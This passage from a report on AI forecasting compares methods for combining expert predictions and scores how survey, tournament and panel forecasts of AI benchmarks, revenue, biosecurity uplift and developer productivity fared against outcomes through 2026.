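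Cotra has since moved much further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. The assumption that it compounds needs the most careful examination.

### Pooling judgements

Pooling requires no past data, so people use it for questions they can't answer with a trend or a model. But it requires rules for combining the answers, and the choice of rules can change the headline date by decades.

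The ESPAI analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski found that this curve often can't pass through all three points, because it has only two adjustable numbers. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method treated that as a small error because it measured errors in percentage points rather than odds. Still, replacing these curves with ones that match every answer barely changed the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

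How the individual forecasts are combined matters much more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people give a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of some milestone by 2050. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%, and neither describes what most of the group believes. The real answers about the automation of every occupation look a bit like this, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100% for dates late this century. The doubters pull the mean down so much that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

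Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence that it is better. He also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, since they ask for nearly the same thing. The two approaches give these years for the 2023 survey:

| What is combined, and how | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

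The 50% date moves by 26 years even though the answers stay the same. Adamczewski would rather publish a range than a single date, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The range is harder to quote, but it is a much better summary.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which averages people's log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. It gives more weight than the ordinary mean to answers near 0% or 100%. If one person answers 10% and another changes their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The method breaks down if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did, and it only makes sense if people who give extreme answers have good reason to be that confident.

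The question format also affects the answers. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent who had to name years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median respondent who had to name probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. A gap that large shows that people don't have a settled date in mind, so a team should ask both ways.

Prediction markets and forecasting websites combine forecasts continuously and react to news faster than surveys. According to RAND, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But their questions need a definition of AGI that can be checked, which usually sets a lower bar. On real-money markets, a bet on a distant date ties up the bettor's money for years, and if few people trade, a rich participant can move the price.

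RAND recommends asking why forecasters disagree before averaging their forecasts. Some expect more computing power to be enough for AGI, some think it will take new ideas, and others expect AGI soon but slow economic effects. The average of their dates may be a date none of them would defend. RAND also notes that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They are probably less independent than RAND suggests, since forecasters read one another's forecasts.

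### Making the first forecast

The team with the method for detecting failing training runs can now answer its three-year question, whether at least three of five named software libraries will include the method by the end of 2029. The team can count similar cases, since there is no trend to extend and a model of how library maintainers make decisions would mostly be guesswork. If it finds 20 comparable methods from earlier years, and three of them reached that level of adoption within about three years, its starting forecast is 15%.

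Five people then each write down a probability before discussing the question. They answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The median is 20%, the geometric mean of odds gives 26%, and the mean is 29%. The rule for combining answers matters much less here than in ESPAI because the answers are closer together, but the team should still choose it in advance. The team should also ask the person who said 60% for their reasons. That person may know, for example, that two of the libraries have already asked for the code, in which case everyone should answer again. The pool can also include an AI system's forecast.

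The team should save the final number with the date, the inputs and the individual answers, because it will need them to revise the forecast. For other questions, the choice of method depends mainly on how far ahead the team is forecasting and what data exist. The limits in this table are rules of thumb.

| Time until the date | Data available | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Regular measurements of the quantity itself | Extend the trend, using log-odds for percentages | Refit it from several starting years |
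| 2 to 5 years | Measurements or estimates of the main causes | Build a model with few inputs | Set each input to its highest and lowest plausible value |
| Up to 5 years | Similar past cases, but no measurements | Count the cases, then pool judgements | Compare the mean with the median |
| 5 to 10 years | Partial measurements and expert opinion | Pool judgements, with a model for the capability | Ask some people for dates and others for probabilities |
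| Over 10 years | Mostly opinion | Pool judgements and give a wide range, alongside written scenarios | Publish the spread of answers with the result |

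## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

One way to choose among these methods is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened. Capability forecasts can usually be checked soonest, and researchers, superforecasters and volunteers have made enough of them since 2016 for a comparison. Most predicted slower progress than occurred, and some of the largest errors are recent.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

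In 2016 AI Impacts asked survey respondents when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they expected many of these within ten years. Those early milestones would give "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts", which the survey team hoped would show how far to trust the other forecasts.

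*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. By Levermore's count, the respondents had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been earlier by the same factor, so the forecasts were not clearly too early or too late overall. Levermore warns that his grading was partly subjective and that he rounded probabilities in a way that was unfair to the experts.

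In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts by their median dates. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by the time he graded the forecasts, and it hadn't.

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time the respondents did badly. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. It had reached three of them before the survey opened. For example, the poker program Pluribus beat a World Series champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected that level of skill in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

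The score of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so nothing could have been late by 2023. Stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If they had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

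The grading is also a bit inconsistent. Alexander counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts but not the 2022 ones. Counting them both times would add two early arrivals.

Alexander suspects that the good result from 2016 was partly luck. Platt's law, a joke among AI watchers, holds that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away because that sounds hard but not impossible. If respondents pick a distance that sounds right rather than a date, their forecasts should slip by six years between surveys six years apart. The median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between that and the zero expected if they had picked fixed dates. Guesses of five to ten years for medium-hard tasks were fairly accurate in 2016, but by 2022 some of those tasks were only months away.

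Researchers now expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than they used to. Portfolio gives the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI from the four survey rounds as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when researchers revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT after its release.

### The 2022 tournament

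XPT participants were expected to be better prepared, since they had months to think and many were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

Four of the questions the institute highlights are about AI. The most surprising result came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Domain experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. If it is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts get (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters get (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The table scores the other three questions the same way, as a rough guide.

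| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |

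Both groups did worse in every row than someone who always answered 50%. However, the four misses probably share one cause and should not be counted as independent failures, since all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022.

Over all 38 questions, the experts (judged on their own subjects) and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters probably made up for their weaker AI forecasts with better ones on other subjects. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters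 expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The result therefore doesn't show that extending trends would have worked on the AI questions.

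### Short-run accuracy and extinction risk

XPT's organisers also wanted to know whether accurate short-run forecasters tend to hold particular views about long-run risks. If these forecasters consistently gave higher or lower chances of extinction, that would be a reason to give their estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

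The AI experts were less wrong about benchmarks than the superforecasters, and they also gave a higher estimate of extinction risk from AI (about 3%, against well under 1%). XPT gives little support for the argument that their accuracy on benchmarks should give their extinction estimate more weight. It doesn't refute the argument either, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and with so few questions, luck could hide a real relationship between accuracy and risk estimates.

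The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress in other forecasts. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

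Earlier forecasts did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. So it is unclear whether adjusting every AI forecast towards faster progress would have helped five years ago.

### Benchmarks one year ahead

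The most accurate forecasts came from the 421 people who took AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024. The research group Epoch AI compared their median answers with the best scores at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
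| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but the survey was still open when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which made the question much easier for those who answered later. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out some strong models, so the true best score may have been higher.

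The median forecast was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld and 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench, but these errors are nearly the same size in log-odds, about 0.57 and 0.55. The Cybench error is larger, at about 1.03. Forecasters expected roughly half of the progress that took place on Cybench.

Epoch AI read written explanations from a few dozen respondents. On Cybench, a hacking test, some had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it, because those would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench, they expected companies to publish high scores, since companies train hard for it and like to advertise their results. That reasoning was sensible, but the SWE-bench score was still lower than they forecast.

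The respondents weren't typical researchers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and of the 73% with experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half the sample expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. This suggests that being enthusiasts in a year of fast progress may not be the only reason the respondents did well, but the sample had too few real sceptics to show how they would have done.

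### Forecasts that events overtook within months

Members of LEAP, the panel that answers repeated waves of questions, had more recent information but forecast less accurately. In the wave from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

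A reader pointed out in reply that this version of the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Some of the forecast's error may be due to luck, although a jump from one problem to five is large.

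The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists also underestimated progress on METR's time horizon.

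Todd's forecast for 2030 was 97%, so he clearly thought AI would more or less finish FrontierMath, but he was wrong about when. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey had less information than Todd but was right about the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how much a small gain at a low score counts on a log scale. He writes that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. That's plausible, though the period since then is less than a year. Of his LEAP forecasts, three fell inside his stated interval and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

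Forecasting was one capability on which superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had drawn roughly level with superforecasters but had not clearly passed them.

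Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on those questions, and the estimate gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should answer the objection better than statistical arguments.

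### Solving a famous open problem

The largest miss by AI researchers is in mathematics. In December 2024 the ESPAI respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, according to Todd. OpenAI announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A wait that researchers expected to last 30 years lasted 21 months. (Thirty years is also exactly the distance in Platt's law, which may be a coincidence.)

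The median date can't be turned into a Brier score because it doesn't show what chance respondents gave to 2026. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.93² = 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

Other groups were less wrong. For example, the LEAP experts whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 60% by 2040 on a somewhat easier question. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One correct prediction doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster, since somebody was bound to have made it.

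The earlier ESPAI rounds included an easier version of the question, about when AI would prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2066 in the 2016 survey and by 2037 in the 2022 survey. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so even the 2022 forecast was about a decade too late.

### Dates set by AI companies

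Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that no other group was. His rule is to expect something in six to 18 months if a leader says it will happen in six.

Others can check a company's public target when its date arrives, but it isn't quite a forecast, because the company can put more people and computing power into meeting it. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI declared the first target met on time. The company described the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

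OpenAI chose the target, wrote the description and judged the result, and there is no agreed test for an intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that AI agents in its research organisation now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The figure measures effort, not useful results, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* adds that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs needed at least one human intervention.

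The claim fairly describes what the system can do, since a real intern also needs a lot of help. But it is not evidence that the March 2028 target is on track. An automated researcher would have to choose its own problems, and that is the part of research OpenAI's agents do least.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd's rule covers only claims about six months, but extending it to both ends of Amodei's range gives July 2026 to January 2029. Such a wide range makes the rule harder to prove wrong but much less useful for planning.

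Others have graded the leaders more harshly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website that tracks famous predictions, counts only the Olympiad gold as a hit among five settled forecasts. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

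The website and Todd disagree partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true four months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. In January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's prediction therefore came true only slightly late at Anthropic, though it was wrong about programmers in general. But the website's oldest miss, a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, is still wrong years later, so it is a miss even with a reasonable allowance for lateness. The website also collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be about something dramatic.

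### Ranges that are too narrow

Median forecasts show whether people tend to predict progress that is too fast or too slow, but not whether they know how unsure they should be. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) tested the latter by asking readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. A well-calibrated person's intervals should contain the answer nine times out of ten.

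Carlini could tell that his readers were overconfident before the results were known. On one question, readers gave a range for the share of participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Their ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Readers could have given wider ranges, even 0% to 100%, which would have been certain to include the result.

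He found the same on every question, both among people who expect AGI soon and among those who think language models will never be useful. Simply expecting more progress would not have been enough. A reader who had moved a narrow range upwards would have been right more often in 2025 and 2026, but the range would still have been too narrow.

Carlini's readers are volunteers who like AI forecasting, and many probably answered quickly. Stating an interval also takes practice, because most people think of the most likely value and add a bit on either side. The ESPAI respondents made the same mistake in 2022, and eight milestones arrived before the dates by which they had given them a 10% chance of arriving.

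### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd's explanation, that forecasters gave too much weight to an older and slower trend, fits the evidence best. It accounts for the misses on Cybench and LiveCodeBench, and for the success on FrontierMath in 2025, when o3 had just made the faster trend obvious. It explains less about mathematics in 2026. Scores on known problems had been rising quickly, but AI had not solved any famous open problems, so forecasters had no trend for those.

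Habit and reputation may also affect forecasts. Alexander's analysis suggests that some respondents choose a comfortable distance, such as thirty years, to avoid sounding like cranks. Forecasters with a reputation to protect may have similar reasons to stay near the consensus. This is hard to test, because the same forecast could come from caution or from timidity.

Critics' more serious objection is that the forecasts with known outcomes may come mostly from the areas where AI improves fastest. Researchers can easily score a forecast when there is a clear measure of success, and companies need the same kind of measure to train an AI system. If the critics are right, someone who learned from these forecasts to expect rapid progress everywhere would overestimate progress in areas that are harder to measure.

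Good evidence supports part of this. Companies train for SWE-bench directly. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike real AI research. Irtafax reports that OpenAI's agents work best where success is clearly defined. Even the Millennium problems fit, since mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than they can find one.

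But the ESPAI milestones don't fit so neatly. One of the nine that arrived early was giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, which is about as hard to score as a task can be. ChatGPT managed it in 2022, when that year's respondents had expected it in 2032. Angry Birds, which keeps its own score, was still unbeaten when Alexander wrote. (Few companies were trying very hard to beat it.)

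The objection also explains why AI improved quickly at measurable tasks, but not why forecasters failed to expect it, since they knew they were forecasting benchmarks. On SWE-bench, respondents allowed for companies training to the test, and their forecasts were too high.

A forecaster who expects slow progress has good reason to move up the date by which AI will write code, prove theorems or run a specified experiment. The case is weaker for deciding which experiment is worth running, because there is no score to train on and almost no record of forecasts to check. The team with the method for catching failing training runs should forecast AI's ability to run experiments separately from its ability to choose them, because its ten-year question about the speed of AI research depends on both.

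## How accurate forecasts of AI's effects have been

Most forecasts of AI capabilities were too cautious. Forecasts of AI's effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others, including some by people who also forecast capabilities. Few of the effect forecasts have reached their target dates, and most of those looked only a year or two ahead.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

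The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey for 2025 forecast most benchmark results well, but they were less accurate about revenue, one of the effects the survey covered. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is a single month's revenue times twelve, so it is higher than the yearly total while a company is growing.)

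Part of the error came from AI Digest's starting figure. It gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI points out that this relied on OpenAI's figure from August 2024, although respondents answered in December and January. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue that triples every year grows by 44% in four months, so a figure only a few months old can be far too low.

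The median revenue forecast was 3.4 times the outdated starting figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct baseline of $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The outdated baseline and the underestimate of growth therefore each lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth, since many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion.

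Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. General caution about AI can't explain her low forecast, because she was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion, but then realised she had just multiplied the supplied figure by a growth rate. The forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also predicted too little revenue, $20.6 billion, although they were too high on three of the five benchmarks.

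Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% were naming computers or advancing technology in late 2024. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents went above 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to lead more people to name AI. The question is a poor measure of concern, since a person can be worried about AI and still name the cost of living. Cotra would rather track the typical rank of AI in people's lists of problems, but she knows of no regular poll that measures it.

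The third group of questions was about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by one level during the year.

| Risk area | Median probability | Did the rating rise? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
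| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI stopped rating it | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time. Respondents went wrong mostly on the biological part of the third rating, because they didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people without expertise. The ratings record a company's judgement of what its model could help someone do, whether or not anyone has done it, so they aren't quite measures of AI's effects.

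AI Digest also let people give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the actual result, so people's uncertainty was about right. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. This is thin evidence that people are more overconfident about effects than about benchmarks, since there was only one question each on revenue and public concern. But it suggests that forecasters who have learned to give sensible ranges for test scores shouldn't assume they can do the same for effects.

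### A virology test and a laboratory trial

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

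The median expert had also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI did so years earlier than forecast, so an expert who stands by both numbers should now accept the higher one. One year without an epidemic would not show whether 1.5% was accurate, because it would fit either figure.

A later experiment tested one step between the score and the epidemic. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them either internet access alone or internet access plus several language models from the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes 77 forecasters' predictions of the share of each group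 that would complete all three tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial gives no sign that the models helped. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a count of people who finished everything doesn't measure whether the models helped others get further. Still, the median forecaster had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and a difference that large should have been visible.

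The two groups of experts, who had overlapping expertise but different members, were wrong in opposite directions. One group expected AI to need five more years to do something it could do almost immediately, and the other expected it to help beginners much more than it did. Even when a model can identify what went wrong with an experiment, a beginner still has to carry out the next one by hand.

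The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. Most of their error came from overestimating novices in general, since they expected 30% to succeed without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy, and none of the comparisons they tested was statistically significant.

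After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These figures could be too low this time, because the forecasters moved them towards a single result from mid-2025, and the virology test had just shown that estimates of AI's ability can go out of date quickly.

### Developers who thought they were faster

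In 2025 METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, according to the abstract of METR's paper, as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

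The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain, but all of the predictions were far off. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which somewhat surprised the programmer Simon Willison. His theory is that AI tools take much more practice than people expect before they save any time.

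The mistaken belief may be the more useful finding for forecasters. Developers who reported finishing in 80% of the usual time had really taken 119%, which is about one and a half times as long as they thought. Many forecasts of how AI will speed up research start from what staff say about their own productivity. If the same bias applied to people who say that AI makes them twice as fast, the true figure would be about 1.3 times. (There is no particular reason why the bias should be the same for other people using better tools. It might well have shrunk.)

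METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Forecasters who use METR's trials to set the present speed-up in a model rely mostly on these two estimates, which METR itself calls an unreliable signal.

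METR's study ran into trouble because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer has ten jobs of ten hours each, and AI cuts one of them to an hour but doesn't speed up the others, it saves 9 hours in 100. But if the developer keeps that one job out of the study, METR measures no saving.

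METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures suggest, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

METR has since tried cheaper ways to estimate how much time AI saves. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher took 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated saving ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The researcher thinks the true effect on productivity is substantially lower, because the transcripts only cover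 work that people chose to give to AI and include tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 estimate covers the same period in which METR measured a slowdown in its first trial. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

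### How much work people do with AI

One of LEAP's forecasts of AI's effects can already be scored. Its experts forecast that people would use generative AI in 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027. The observed figure for 2025 was about 5.7%. The question, as quoted in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, resolves using a later version of a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

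The forecast for 2025 was therefore about 30% too low, although the experts made it when much of the year was over. The outdated baseline may again be the reason. In the data behind the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share was already 4.1% in late 2024, so the forecast of 4% implied no growth. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had risen to 6.3%.

If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be around 11% or 12% in 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be 17% to 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the public forecast 10%, close to the first projection, and experts forecast 18%, close to the second. Less than two years of data is too little to tell which projection is right. The 2027 resolution won't help much either, because the two projections are nearly the same for that year.

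The measure is imprecise because it depends on people remembering how long they used AI. An earlier paper on the same surveys, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, could only place the share of work hours spent using AI between 1% and 7%. Both the forecast and the result for 2025 fall within that range.

Counting hours doesn't show how much more people produce, either. The same workers estimate that AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026, up from 1.6% in late 2024. If every saved hour went into extra work of the same value, output per hour would be about 2% higher than without AI, and the gain since 2024 would be about a third of a percentage point a year. Ordinary variation in productivity statistics could easily hide a gain that small. The estimate could be too high, as it was for METR's developers, or too low, if AI lets people do things they would never have attempted.

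Most forecasts of output and employment have later dates. In the most quoted one, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has since said that AI may also change and expand some kinds of work. The warning has no agreed list of the jobs it covers and no source for counting them.

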